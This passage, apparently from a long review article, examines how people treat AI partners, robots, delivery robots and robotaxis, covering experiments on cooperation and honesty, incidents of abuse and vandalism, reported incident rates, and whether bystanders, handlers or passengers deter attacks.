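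People also used different strategies with the two kinds of partner. With a human, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move, which about 40% of players did. With the AI, about 40% cooperated every time, compared with 15% with a human. Because cooperation was so common, the researchers had little opportunity to see how people would respond to betrayal.

In other experiments, people still cooperated less when they knew they faced an AI. Anwar and Georgalos list three from 2025, led by Dvorak, Engel and von Schenk. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes this penalty as a recurrent finding but concludes that AI neither consistently reduces nor consistently increases cooperation. For a machine that must disclose that it is a machine, the most useful result may be the high level of cooperation that followed a short conversation before the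 game, though a robotaxi has little chance to talk with a pedestrian.

### Hurting robots

Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University in the Netherlands asked people to shake a small robot hard. They felt guiltier when the robot played a crying sound or widened its "eyes" to look sad than when it did nothing. In another experiment, Wieringa let people choose between shaking the robot and doing a boring task. According to Popular Science, most people had no problem shaking a silent robot, but they chose the boring task once it made pitiful sounds.

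Pity is the obvious explanation, but some people may have taken the boring task to stop the unpleasant sound of crying. Testing a robot that made an equally unpleasant mechanical screech could help separate these explanations. Guilt in response to the robot's eyes is harder to explain by unpleasant noise, since the eyes were silent.

A story about a robot can have a similar effect even if the robot doesn't react. In an experiment published in 2015, Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to strike a small, insect-like toy robot. People hesitated longer when the researchers had given the toy a name and a personal history. Hesitating is weaker evidence of restraint than refusing, because someone who hesitates may still strike the robot.

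How people treat a robot is also related to how much of a mind they think it has. In *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018), people could verbally abuse a virtual robot, and those who attributed less of a mind to it responded more aggressively. This is a correlation, so people who wanted to insult the robot may have found it convenient to think it had no mind. The researchers expected that priming participants with thoughts of power would make them see less of a mind in the robot, but it did not.

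In April 2026, after Uber Eats had introduced delivery robots in Philadelphia, the local outlet Billy Penn and Temple University's own Temple Now reported on experiments by the Temple psychologist Lindsay Ouellette. Both articles draw on Ouellette's 2025 doctoral dissertation, which contains four experiments about a food delivery robot. Ouellette had also presented two experiments at a conference in May 2025 as *From Fiction to Friction*.

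The dissertation compares instrumental violence, which a person uses to get something, with moral violence, which the person thinks the robot deserves. People could get $100 for kicking the robot in the instrumental case, while in the moral case the robot had malfunctioned or got in the way. People were more willing to kick it for the money, which surprised Ouellette. A story about robots taking people's jobs did not change their willingness to hurt the robot.

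The result depends heavily on the $100 reward. People might care more about a malfunction than about 50 cents, and Ouellette's comparison does not show how large the reward must be before it matters more. Offering money for a kick also implies permission, so a person who accepts has less reason to fear disapproval than someone who kicks a stranger's robot on the pavement. The experiments measured how willing people were to be aggressive, and they may be less aggressive with a real robot in front of them.

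Making the robot look more human did not make people less willing to harm it. In the conference version, however, describing the robot in dehumanising terms increased aggression. Persuading people to hurt a robot may therefore be easier than designing one they won't hurt. Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia have eyes with changing expressions, according to Billy Penn, but these may do little to protect them.

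The findings from Philadelphia and the Netherlands are compatible because a cry, unlike a face that is always there, follows from what the person has just done and makes the harm seem real. The temptations were also very different. Wieringa's participants had to put up with a boring task to spare the robot, and Ouellette's had to give up $100. Researchers could test which difference matters by offering people several sums to shake a robot that cries, a robot that only has a face and a plain robot.

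### Missing victim or missing judge

In the Trust game, the researchers recorded every choice whether the partner was human or software, and the main difference was whether anyone lost money by the choice. In the Zurich experiment, the research budget paid for every lie, and the main difference was whether a person was there to hear it. People behaved worse when no one lost money and when no one heard the lie, so the lack of a victim and the lack of someone to judge them each seem to matter.

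The separation is not perfect, because a human partner in the Trust game finds out that someone took everything and may think badly of that anonymous person. Some of the kindness towards humans could come from wanting to avoid this. The coin experiment is cleaner because the students took the same money from the same budget in all conditions. The difference in guilt towards human and AI partners also suggests that the lack of a victim matters, but the researchers asked about guilt after people had chosen, when anyone who had taken the money had a reason to play down the harm.

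An experiment could separate the effect of being judged by a person from the effect of harming one. People would report their coin tosses to either a live person or a machine, and a false claim would cost either a named participant or a large company money. If being judged matters most, people should lie less to the live person, regardless of who loses the money. If the victim matters most, they should lie less when the money comes from the participant, even if they are reporting to a machine.

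Who needs to be visible depends on whether people treat machines better because they see a human victim or because someone might judge them. A sleeping passenger or a sign naming the owner of a small delivery business could make the victim real to people. A staff member on a live call could judge them without being at any risk. Wieringa's robot gave people an apparent victim even though no person would suffer, but an experimenter who might hear the crying could also have served as a judge.

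### From small stakes to streets and markets

The honesty results are the easiest to apply outside the laboratory, because a false refund claim may be worth about as much as the 20 francs on offer in Zurich. Maréchal and colleagues cite studies in which similar coin-tossing tasks predicted fare dodging on public transport, misbehaviour at school and rule-breaking in prison. Those studies do not show that the gap between lying to a person and lying to a machine is as large for a customer with a real complaint.

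Real customers can also choose between dealing with a person and a machine. In a second experiment with 380 students, Maréchal and colleagues let people choose between the online form and a call for their next set of tosses. About half chose each, but students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for every additional success they had reported earlier. An unattended service may therefore attract dishonest customers as well as tempt honest ones. Its losses could be greater than an experiment with random assignment would suggest, while customers of the staffed alternative could appear more honest than if everyone had to use it. The researchers suggest that companies could use this choice to decide whose claims to audit.

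Larger sums could change behaviour in either direction. A customer has more reason to lie for $2,000 than for $2, but also has to live with a worse lie and may face prosecution. Players in the Trust game could take the money without risk. Companies can close the accounts of customers who cheat repeatedly, which makes those customers' position more like that of players in the repeated game with GPT-5.2, where exploiting the partner was not profitable.

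These experiments resemble traffic less closely. In the Chicken game, both players earn nothing if neither yields. Cooperation with human and AI partners differed by 13 percentage points when players had 60 cents to gain and faced no danger. On the street, people risk injuries such as a broken leg to save a few seconds.

The results are least useful for predicting damage. Wieringa's and Ouellette's experiments gave people a reason and permission to be rough. Vandals on the street don't have a researcher's approval and usually don't get a cash reward, though some film themselves for attention online. They may be angry, drunk or with friends, and they risk arrest.

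## Delivery robots and other robots in public places

The most direct evidence of how nearby people affect the way a machine is treated comes from a shopping centre in Osaka. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) drove Robovie 2, a wheeled robot with a head and arms, along the centre's corridors by remote control. When someone stood in its way, the robot played a polite request to step aside. If the person didn't move, it went in the opposite direction.

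IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes how some children blocked a robot on purpose, mostly when they were in groups and no adults were nearby. This often escalated to insults, punches and kicks. One child called the robot an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle.

### Steering a robot towards adults

Brščić and colleagues built a statistical model of when abuse was likely and combined it with a simulation of how people move around the building. The robot treated anyone shorter than 1.4 metres, about the height of an average ten-year-old, as a child. It estimated the risk of abuse from how long people had been interacting with it, how crowded the area was, and whether the people around it were above or below that height. When the risk was too high, the robot changed course towards a busier area or a taller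 person.

The longer a robot stays around children, the more likely they are to start abusing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of abuse starting is 5% in any given minute. Over ten minutes, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a nearby adult cuts the risk to 1% a minute, the ten-minute figure falls to just under 10%. A robot that leaves after two minutes also faces a risk of about 10%, even with no adult nearby.

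Brščić and colleagues found that children in a real shopping centre abused the robot less often when it used the escape rule. However, the rule both moves the robot away from the children and brings it closer to adults, and either could explain the improvement. Testing a robot that left just as early but went somewhere quiet would help separate the two explanations.

The original pattern of abuse has a similar problem, because nobody randomly assigned adults to children. An adult near a child is often a parent, who can scold the child by name and take them home. Children who roam a shopping centre in groups may also be bolder to begin with. A tall stranger may therefore protect a robot less than the model predicts.

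Even so, the pattern fits the guardian explanation better than the others. An adult in the corridor can disapprove or step in, but does not signal for the robot, get hurt when someone hits it, or make it less novel. The remote operator was in a position to know about the abuse, but that alone did not prevent it.

### The children's reasons

Tatsuya Nomura and his colleagues asked the children why they had done it, and over 13 days obtained usable interviews from 23 who had seriously abused the robot. Most had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed abusing it. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74% described the robot as human-like and 13% as machine-like. Half believed their behaviour was stressful or painful for the robot.

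These answers count against the idea that people mistreat machines because they see no victim, because a child who keeps hitting a robot they think is in pain has a victim in mind. The robot's reaction may even be part of the fun. But the children were answering an adult who had just seen them misbehave, and some may have said the robot felt pain because that seemed to be the right answer.

In Osaka, Nomura and colleagues interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so their results don't contradict the laboratory finding that people who see less of a mind in a robot treat it more aggressively. If a higher share of the children who left the robot alone, say 95%, thought it was human-like, that view would still be associated with gentler treatment.

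Young people in a town behaved much like the children in Osaka. In *How safe are service robots in urban environments?*, Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues (2010) found that they were extremely curious about a service robot and quite often aggressive towards it. The researchers call this "bullying", defined as any improper and violent behaviour intended to damage a robot or impede its work. The definition covers both a teenager who blocks a robot for fun and one who breaks its sensors, although the two may respond quite differently to an onlooker.

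Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, point out that human overseers could stop the abuse but would often defeat the purpose of using robots. The escape rule avoids this problem by relying on adults who are already there. It suits a robot that patrols a building better than one delivering a hot meal, which can't keep making detours to find a crowd.

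### Helping robots that are stuck

Delivery robots travel on pavements at little more than walking pace. They are small enough for an adult to tip over, and they often need help. In autumn 2021, students in San José, California, spent twelve hours watching robots from the company Kiwibot, each about half a metre long with a face on a screen. The robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times. *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022) reports that bystanders freed or righted them every time. Construction workers untangled one from wires on their site.

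People helped in all 12 cases, so if the cases were independent, the true share of cases in which people help is probably at least 78%. The students stayed some distance behind to avoid influencing anyone. But they worked in the daytime, and most of the people they watched were new to the robots.

The most common reaction was to take a photograph. The next most common was to get in the robot's way, for example by accident while taking a picture or by stepping in front of it out of curiosity. A few people stepped in front of it repeatedly or followed it for a while. Nobody threw anything at a robot or vandalised one, either on the wide, uncrowded pavements downtown or in a busy shopping centre.

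A test of the guardian explanation needs that comparison of busy and quiet places, but twelve hours is too short to study a rare event. If a delivery takes half an hour and people vandalise robots on 2% of deliveries, the students had about a 60% chance of seeing no vandalism. So they could not have told whether empty streets were more dangerous for the robots.

*Inconsequential Encounters* (Dobrosovestnova, 2025) describes four days of observing Starship Technologies' delivery robots in Tallinn, Estonia, in December 2021. Two of those days came after heavy snowfall, and the robots often got stuck. Three passers-by freed robots by clearing the snow with a foot or gently pushing them. Another lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's way, and another pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing. Some people stood in front of a robot or nudged it to see what it would do, but Dobrosovestnova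 saw nothing worse. The study doesn't report how many stuck robots got no help, so these five cases don't show how often people helped.

Starship's engineers work in Estonia, and locals are proud of the robots, so people in Tallinn may be unusually kind to them. Online, people called the robots cute and hard-working. One person was angry that somebody had filmed a struggling robot instead of helping it. Others objected that helping a company's robot was unpaid work, and one advised people to let stuck robots rust.

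Dobrosovestnova suggests that freeing a robot can count as labour, since it saves the owner money. It can also be care, including care for other people in the community, with the robot as a stand-in for them. Dobrosovestnova cites research on a robotic chair in university cafés, where people helped partly for the sake of the humans behind the robot and partly to make others think well of them. If these motives are common, people can treat an unattended machine well because they are thinking of humans they can't see, or because someone is watching them.

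### Who was watching the helpers

TikTok videos offer some evidence about the second motive. For *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024) searched the site in November 2022 and found 612 videos. After removing videos such as duplicates, advertisements, staged scenes and heavily edited clips, they analysed 117 videos and 2,067 comments.

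In the videos, 14 robots could not continue on their own, and passers-by helped 13 of them. Seven people pushed a robot free, and six pressed a button or moved an obstacle. All seven who pushed, and at least four of the other six, were filming or knew that someone else was, so at least 11 of the 13 helpers may have had an audience in mind. They may have helped anyway, and a video of someone helping is also more likely to reach TikTok than a video of someone walking past.

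Six people deliberately stepped in front of a robot to test it, and one of them pretended to tie a shoelace. At least four of the six were filming or knew about the camera. Another eight acts were playful: five people chased a robot, two pretended to kick one, and one put a drinks can on top of one. Nobody interfered with a stuck robot, and people seem to have felt sympathy for it because it was helpless, even though that also made it easy to hurt.

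Of the 2,067 comments, 35 mentioned doing something reckless to a robot, such as kicking it over or ramming it with a car, but 204 supported helping robots in trouble or sympathised with them. Only three opposed helping. Yu and colleagues note that researchers in the field have seen more bullying than appeared in these videos, perhaps because people who abuse robots are less likely to post the evidence. Their search also favoured robots in difficulty, because it looked for delivery robot videos with the words "lost" or "why".

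### Handlers and remote staff

Early trials of delivery robots often included a handler who walked with the robot. San Francisco's 2017 permit rules required a human operator within 30 feet of each robot. These trials could have shown whether a handler prevents abuse, but neither the companies nor the cities seem to have published separate incident rates for accompanied and unaccompanied robots.

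Simply comparing how people treat robots before and after companies withdraw the handlers would also be misleading. Companies tend to do this once the robots work reliably and local people are used to them. By then, people may be testing the robots out of curiosity less often, which would make the handlers look less useful than they were. Handlers also hide people's kindness, since nobody needs to rescue a robot when its handler is next to it.

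A company could test whether a visible handler reduces abuse by sending one out with a random half of its robots, on the same routes and at the same hours as the rest. If, hypothetically, people abused unaccompanied robots on 2% of deliveries and accompanied ones on 0.5%, about 860 deliveries of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The handler should wear a uniform on some runs and ordinary clothes on others. If abuse fell only when the handler wore a uniform, that would suggest people were responding to the presence of a worker rather than of just any other person.

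Remote staff are much more common than handlers, but their numbers and duties vary. The Chicago Sun-Times reported that in Chicago, a human always monitors each of Coco Robotics' robots remotely, while Serve Robotics' robots mostly drive themselves and staff step in when necessary. Starship says more than 99% of its deliveries are fully autonomous, according to a commentary in the AI Incident Database. If actual supervision prevented abuse, people should abuse Coco's robots less often than Serve's, but the two companies have not published the rates needed to compare them. Pedestrians also cannot easily tell which robots someone is watching.

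Many people assume that a person is controlling a delivery robot. Of the 62 TikTok comments about who or what controlled the robots, 41 expressed the belief that it was a human operator. This belief can discourage people from mistreating the robots. In The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?*, the writer longed to kick a Kiwibot in Berkeley, California, but never did. This was partly because the robots had cameras and kicking one was not worth an arrest, and partly because the workers in Colombia who supervised them did not need a harder job.

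But knowing about the workers also made some people in Berkeley angrier. Kiwibot paid the workers less than $2 an hour, and the student government passed a bill condemning the company for it. Other residents worried about who was watching them through the robots' cameras. In Philadelphia, a passer-by called Uber Eats robots "police surveillance bots", although there is no evidence that they work with the local police. Advertising remote staff may therefore deter some vandals but provoke others.

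### How often people damage delivery robots

The best-known figure also comes from Berkeley. Kiwibot's chief executive, Felipe Chávez, told The Bold Italic that the robots had completed 80,000 deliveries there, with vandalism reported during about 1,600 of them, or 2%. Chávez did not say what counted as vandalism or who reported it. A remote worker watching the camera might log every kick, while a mechanic would notice only the ones that left a dent. Since 1,600 is exactly 2% of 80,000, it may have been calculated from a rough percentage.

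Most of the incidents must have been minor. In 2018, Daily Bruin's *Human interference with Kiwi bots may result in reduced service quality* put the Berkeley fleet at about 100 robots, while The Spoon's *How's My Programming?* put it at 50. That makes an average of at least 16 incidents per robot. A Kiwibot cost $2,500, according to Wilkins's *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*. If every incident had destroyed a robot, the damage would have been $4 million, or $50 per delivery, which no company delivering burgers and bubble tea could afford.

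The figure also doesn't mean that 1,600 people attacked robots, since the same people may have been involved in several incidents. Chávez had to arrange a meeting with some teenage skateboarders who kept harassing the robots. If a small group causes many of the incidents, the rate depends heavily on whether that group is around, and talking to its members may reduce incidents more than redesigning the robot would.

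According to Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, falls, infrastructure and human interference together prevented robots from completing 11 of a recent 10,000 deliveries (Business Insider, 2026). He also said that people kicked, rode on or defaced robots on fewer than 1% of 100,000 trips (Semafor, *Robot companies contend with human mischief*, 2026).

| Company and source | Rate | What the rate counts | What it leaves out |
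|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwibot, in The Bold Italic | 2% of 80,000 deliveries | Deliveries with reported vandalism, not defined | Anything nobody reported |
| Serve, in Business Insider | 0.11% of 10,000 deliveries | Deliveries not completed, from several causes | Abuse that did not stop the delivery |
| Serve, in Semafor | Under 1% of 100,000 trips | Trips on which people mistreated a robot | How far under 1% the rate was |

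Kiwibot's 2% is about 18 times Serve's 0.11%, but the real gap in mistreatment may be smaller because Serve's figure counts only failed deliveries. Kashani says that Serve's robots are built to withstand being kicked over. A robot that somebody kicks over and somebody else sets upright can still deliver the food, so the incident would appear in a count like Kiwibot's but not among Serve's 11 failures. For example, if Serve's true rate of mistreatment were 0.9%, Kiwibot's would be only about twice as high.

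All three rates come from executives talking to journalists, and operators do not seem to have published rates in company filings. Chief executives have a reason to describe abuse as rare, especially when they want to enter new cities. But they also have better data than anyone else, and the low figures are plausible because street observers have seldom seen serious damage.

### What the damage costs

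A low incident rate per trip can still mean frequent incidents across a fleet. About 100 delivery robots operate in Chicago, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. If each made ten deliveries a day, a rate of 0.1% would produce about one incident a day, and Kiwibot's rate would produce 20.

The cost also depends on how bad the typical incident is. The Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia cost about $10,000 each. With one incident per 1,000 deliveries, the loss would average $10 per delivery if every incident destroyed a robot, but 10 cents if the average repair cost $100. Executives at Serve and Coco told Semafor that abuse was not a notable cost, which suggests that their usual repair costs closer to $100 than to $10,000. Serve has cleaners who remove graffiti at night.

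Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, had feared much worse. He remembered people in the Los Angeles neighbourhood of Westwood kicking over rental scooters or throwing them into trees, and told Business Insider that scooters used to "evaporate in a week". A company could not afford to lose robots at anything near that rate, because they cost far more. Scooters and robots were both unattended on the same sort of pavement, so the absence of a person cannot explain why robots have fared better. Robots keep moving, carry cameras and are seldom left lying across the pavement, and many people find them cute.

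People may also treat the robots more gently as they get used to them. The Daily Bruin described curious people in Berkeley testing what the robots could survive. An engineering student who spent less than an hour on the campus saw a cyclist ride into one to see what would happen. But after almost two years of deliveries, people had generally become more accepting. The curiosity explanation predicts this change, although the evidence for it comes from someone speaking about the service, not from a count of incidents.

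Anger may last longer, because a robot that has become an ordinary sight can still be a convenient target for a grievance against its owner. For some Berkeley residents, the robots stood for gentrification, lost delivery jobs and the power of technology companies. One graduate thought the robots were cute and had no wish to attack them, but was still rather glad to hear that they might be gone. Chávez called Berkeley "a war zone" for robots and put a personal phone number on them so that people could complain to a person.

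### The attacks of 2026

Around midnight on a Saturday in March 2026, someone in Philadelphia kicked over an Uber Eats robot near a trolley full of people singing karaoke. The robots had been in the city for 18 days. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) reports that the trolley's security cameras recorded the kick. Earlier that month, a pedestrian had sat on a robot during a delivery, and someone else had written "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. The police were not investigating either case.

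The kick fits the guardian explanation in several ways. For example, it happened late at night, and nobody in charge of the robot was there. The service was supposed to stop at 10 pm, so the robot should not have been out. Passengers on a party trolley were nearby, but they were in no position to stop a stranger on the pavement and may have found the kick funny. An adult in an Osaka shopping centre is much more likely to tell a child off. Researchers therefore need to record who is nearby and whether they object, as well as how many people there are.

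Wilkins collected further cases from Britain and the United States. In Sheffield, someone sprayed "off our streets" on two of Starship's robots, and in Leeds two men threw a robot into a bush. Accounts linked to a group of Los Angeles influencers posted clips of members beating up a Coco robot. The people in Los Angeles evidently wanted to be watched, so fear of an audience cannot have deterred them. The Sheffield message was also meant to be read, though whoever sprayed it may not have wanted to be seen doing so.

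Such reports cannot show whether damage is becoming more common. Thousands of robots now work in cities, and the number of attacks could rise while the rate per delivery falls. Reporters also learn mostly about attacks that somebody filmed or that left a striking picture. Filming usually requires a person at the scene, so attacks with onlookers are bound to be overrepresented among the best-known cases.

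Police records would have a different bias. Starship reported the Sheffield damage to the police, whereas Serve does not call them or try to identify the attacker unless a situation is dangerous. Two cities with the same amount of vandalism could therefore have very different crime figures if different companies operate there. Chicago's 311 line for residents' complaints now has a category for delivery robots, but it collects concerns about the robots, not the companies' complaints about people.

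### Recording who was nearby

Apart from the work in Osaka, almost none of this evidence records who was near the robot when someone abused it. The companies could supply this information, because the robots need cameras or other sensors to avoid people. For each incident, an operator could note how many people were within ten metres, whether any were adults, and whether anyone was with the attacker.

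The operator would also need the same details for a random sample of moments when nothing happened, since robots spend much of their time among people. Suppose that 60% of attacks happened with a bystander in view. That might suggest that bystanders make no difference, or even encourage attacks. But if the robots had a bystander in view for 90% of their working time, attacks would be six times as frequent per hour when nobody was around:

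(40 / 10) ÷ (60 / 90) = 6.

Privacy rules could make it harder to record who is near a robot when someone attacks it. Several people interviewed in San José were worried about what happened to the robots' video, and the city had not allowed the robots to record anything during its trial. A robot could store only a count of the people around it instead of images, but a count would not distinguish the attacker's friends from other bystanders.

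## Robotaxis in service: attacks with and without people inside

Robotaxi companies know whether a passenger or safety operator was on board during each attack, but outsiders have to piece this together from police files and news reports. Even these sources show that a visible person does not reliably protect an automated car.

### Chandler's safety operators

Waymo began testing self-driving vans in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2016. Most of the trouble was in the suburb of Chandler, where a police detective had counted at least 21 attacks on the vans since 2017, according to KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019). Ryan Randazzo of The Arizona Republic, who broke the story, said in KGOU's *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019) that a safety operator had been on board in every case. Phoenix New Times' *Top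 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* also reports this.

Some attackers almost certainly saw the operator. According to a New York Times report carried by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, one man pulled up beside a van and threatened the employee inside with a piece of plastic pipe. Another waved a revolver at a van and the person at the wheel. Someone else ran out of a park around noon, slashed the tyre of a van waiting at a junction and fled on foot. In neighbouring Tempe, a man followed an operator around town, yelling and showing off a metal pipe, according to Phoenix New Times' *People Are Attacking Driverless Waymo Vehicles in Tempe, Too*.

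These people had a human victim and a witness in front of them, and several acted in daylight, so an empty seat can't explain the attacks. But the attacks don't show that the operators made no difference. If nearly every van had an operator, the attacks would involve operators either way, and without them there might have been 21 attacks or 200.

The operators were also weak guardians. Several told the police that Waymo preferred not to prosecute, and officers wrote that the company was often unwilling to hand over video. Waymo disputed this and said that it reported dangerous incidents and had supplied footage. When a drunk man stood in front of a van because he was sick of seeing them in his neighbourhood, the employee inside told police that the company would rather stop sending vans there. The man got a warning. Attackers may not have known about the company's reluctance at first, but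 some attacked repeatedly and had time to learn of it. One man threw rocks on four occasions in September 2017, and a Jeep forced vans off the road at least six times.

An operator can also give an attacker a more satisfying response. After a driver harassed two vans in June 2018, Waymo told Chandler police that such behaviour was making its operators switch to manual driving. This temporarily achieved the goal of anyone who wanted the automation off the road. Randazzo pointed out that the sudden switch can itself be dangerous.

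Waymo said its vans were covering more than 25,000 miles a day in Arizona. At that pace they would have driven about 18 million miles in two years, or roughly 1.2 reported attacks per million miles. The true rate was probably higher, because the fleet was smaller at first and some of the miles were outside Chandler. The Drive's *People Rage Against Waymo Self-Driving Cars by Pointing Guns at Them* also reports that operators usually contacted Waymo's own dispatch centre when people harassed them, so the police may not have heard about every case.

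Once Waymo started running some cars in Chandler with nobody at the wheel, incidents there might have allowed a direct comparison between cars with and without a safety operator. Phoenix New Times' *Angry Residents, Abrupt Stops* describes police reports from the 15 months after January 2020, including five cases of harassment or vandalism in Chandler. One person threw eggs at several cars, and another punched a mirror until it broke. At least three of the five cases involved a safety operator. However, estimates at the time were that no more than 10% of the cars ran without one. If people harassed both kinds of car equally often, there was at least a 59% chance that all five cases would involve an operator (0.9⁵), so five cases are too few to reveal even a large difference.

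### What residents made of the operators

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 52 residents, 14 of whom said the cars had made them curious. One looked inside every passing car to see whether it had a driver.

Some interviewees treated a safety operator much like an ordinary driver. One made eye contact with the person inside, who then held the car back and waved them through. Another was comfortable when someone was in the car but otherwise preferred to wait until it had gone. A third had never seen a safety operator in San Francisco gesture or make eye contact, so the operator's presence alone may be what reassures people.

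Nordhoff and colleagues conclude that attentive operators helped the cars seem safe and predictable, and may matter most early in deployment. But one of the people they quote on this theme said that operators were "not paying attention". If operators like these still reassure pedestrians, they do so by appearing to supervise the car.

People who trusted the cars were more likely to describe taking advantage of them. One interviewee enjoyed stepping off the kerb at the last second to make a car stop. A cyclist gradually slowed down in front of a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, until the car stopped. The correlation between trust and taking advantage fits the lost-threat explanation, but it is weak evidence. The researchers sorted the interviews into about 80 themes, which makes more than 3,000 possible pairs, and chance alone would make roughly 150 of them significant at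 the usual 5% level.

With no driver in the car, there was also no one to be angry with. One interviewee used to yell at drivers who cut in, and sometimes gave them the finger, but no longer bothered when the car was driverless. The interviews are less informative about serious damage, because someone who has slashed a tyre is unlikely to volunteer for a 45-minute interview. The questions also dealt mainly with recognising the cars and communicating with them, so few people had reason to mention whether an operator's presence had ever held them back.

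### Cones on empty cars

In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns against cars and for public transport, showed people how to stop a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The group was protesting ahead of a California Public Utilities Commission vote on whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their services. In its video, the group told viewers to "make sure the car is empty", according to Fortune (2023).

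The group suspected that the cone blocked some of the car's laser sensors. According to an account reproduced in *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (Schneier, 2023), a human driver could not drive safely with a cone on the bonnet either, but could get out and remove it. A driverless car has to wait for someone to come, and the activists told a reporter that company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

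That reporter followed four members of the group for Mission Local (2023). The members said their enemies were "cars, not people in cars", and tried to leave cars with passengers alone. Dark windows made this difficult, and they once tried to put a cone on a Waymo car with a woman inside, who swore at them. Afterwards they agreed to call "clear" once they were sure a car was empty. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) describes a masked pair checking for occupants before riding away on electric bicycles.

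This is the best evidence from the street that a person on board can protect an automated car, even without driving it. The activists announced their rule in advance and tightened it after a mistake. The protection also depended on what they could see, since the woman behind the dark glass protected the car only after they noticed her.

It is less clear why they spared occupied cars. Their slogan suggests that they may not have wanted to strand or frighten anyone. Stranding a passenger would also have been bad publicity for a group that wanted to be "provocative" instead of disruptive. Another possible reason is that a passenger could get out and remove the cone. Knowing whether they also spared cars with sleeping passengers would help separate these motives.

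Bystanders did little to protect the cars. A passing cyclist called out "Good job!", and an older pedestrian told the group to keep up the good work because he wanted "a guy driving, not a robot". Because these witnesses approved, they could not serve as guardians. On their most successful night, a handful of activists on bicycles stopped about ten cars, including at least one repeat. Cruise was running about 300 cars in the city at night and Waymo about 100 at any time, so this was up to 2.5% of the cars on the street.

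### Passengers as targets

In January 2026, a man crossed the road in front of a Waymo car in San Francisco, turned back and began screaming at the three passengers. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill them for giving money to a robot, according to The New York Times in *Trapped! Inside a Self-Driving Car During an Anti-Robot Attack* (2026). Passenger Doug Fulop phoned the police and Waymo, whose support staff said he could not drive the car away and they could not tell it to move while someone stood close by. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder* reports that the attack lasted six minutes. It ended when a crowd gathered in support of the attacker, who then moved far enough from the car for it to leave.

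The man could see the people inside and blamed them for being customers, whereas the coning activists spared passengers because they saw them as outsiders to the dispute. Whether a visible passenger protects a robotaxi may therefore depend on whose side an angry person thinks the passenger is on. The same could be true of Chandler's safety operators, who were helping to train a machine that many residents did not want.

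Attacks on people aboard controversial machines long predate robotaxis. The Autopian reports that in 1829, out-of-work mill workers stoned Goldsworthy Gurney's steam carriage on its way from London to Bath and injured its stoker.

A passenger can also be the only reason someone stops the car. In 2024, a man stood in front of a Waymo car to harass the woman inside and try to get her phone number. He had no apparent quarrel with the car and took advantage of its cautious driving to reach her. The AI Incident Database's *‘They’re going to kill me’* (2026) describes another San Francisco case, in which vandals smashed a robotaxi at a traffic light with a rider trapped in the front seat.

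A taxi driver would have driven away from Fulop's attacker. The three passengers could be hurt and could call for help, but they could not control the car, and the remote staff could talk to them but would not move it. A driver therefore protects a vehicle in a way a passenger does not, by driving it away before the attacker can do much damage. This would lower the harm from an attack even if drivers deterred nobody.

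Reports of trapped passengers are also a poor guide to how often people attack occupied cars compared with empty ones. A frightened rider can tell others about an attack, whereas a company may replace an empty car's window without publicizing the damage.

### Fires, protest and symbols

In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people destroyed at least five Waymo cars and covered them with messages against ICE, the federal immigration agency. Aragon Research's *When Robotaxis Get Attacked* reports that Waymo had no reason to believe the protests were about its cars. The New Republic's *The Symbolic Power of Burning Waymo Robotaxis* argues that it was no accident that the cars protesters burned were driverless.

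*Robot Vandalism* (2026), a paper from a conference on human–robot interaction, examines the Los Angeles fires alongside two earlier attacks. In 2015, somebody in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a small talking robot that relied on strangers for lifts. In 2017, people in San Francisco vandalised a Knightscope K5, a security robot that an animal shelter was using to patrol the pavements around its building, where homeless people had been camping. The paper argues that some such damage is ideological or political, and that people may damage a robot to express something or as a tactic in a wider struggle over public space and power. It objects to treating such damage as senseless or merely immoral.

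The paper draws on sociological theories of vandalism. *Defacing the map* (2014) describes an influential classification from 1973, in which the criminologist Stanley Cohen sorted vandals by purpose. Besides malicious damage, Cohen's types include theft, revenge, damage during children's play, and damage meant to draw attention to a cause. Sutton later added vandalism for status among peers.

A visible person should affect these types differently. Someone who kicks a car for fun can easily stop if it might lead to an arrest or an injury, and can find another car. A protester may have already accepted those risks and may want witnesses, so a safety operator who films the attack helps publicize the protest. Revenge is even harder for a visible employee to deter, because the attacker may see the employee as a representative of the company.

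But political motives can also restrain people. Safe Street Rebel's cause gave its members a reason to avoid involving passengers, and a cone does no lasting damage. How a political attacker treats somebody in the car therefore also depends on whether harming that person would help or discredit the cause.

Ryan Calo of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab suggests in *Waymos’ lack of humanity may help rationalize violence, Co-Director says* (2025) that robotaxis are easy targets because they do not resemble people. He doubts that people would treat "something that felt more like a person" the same way. But people also attacked hitchBOT, which had arms, legs and a smiling face, and the Chandler vans, which had humans at the wheel.

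### Motives inferred afterwards

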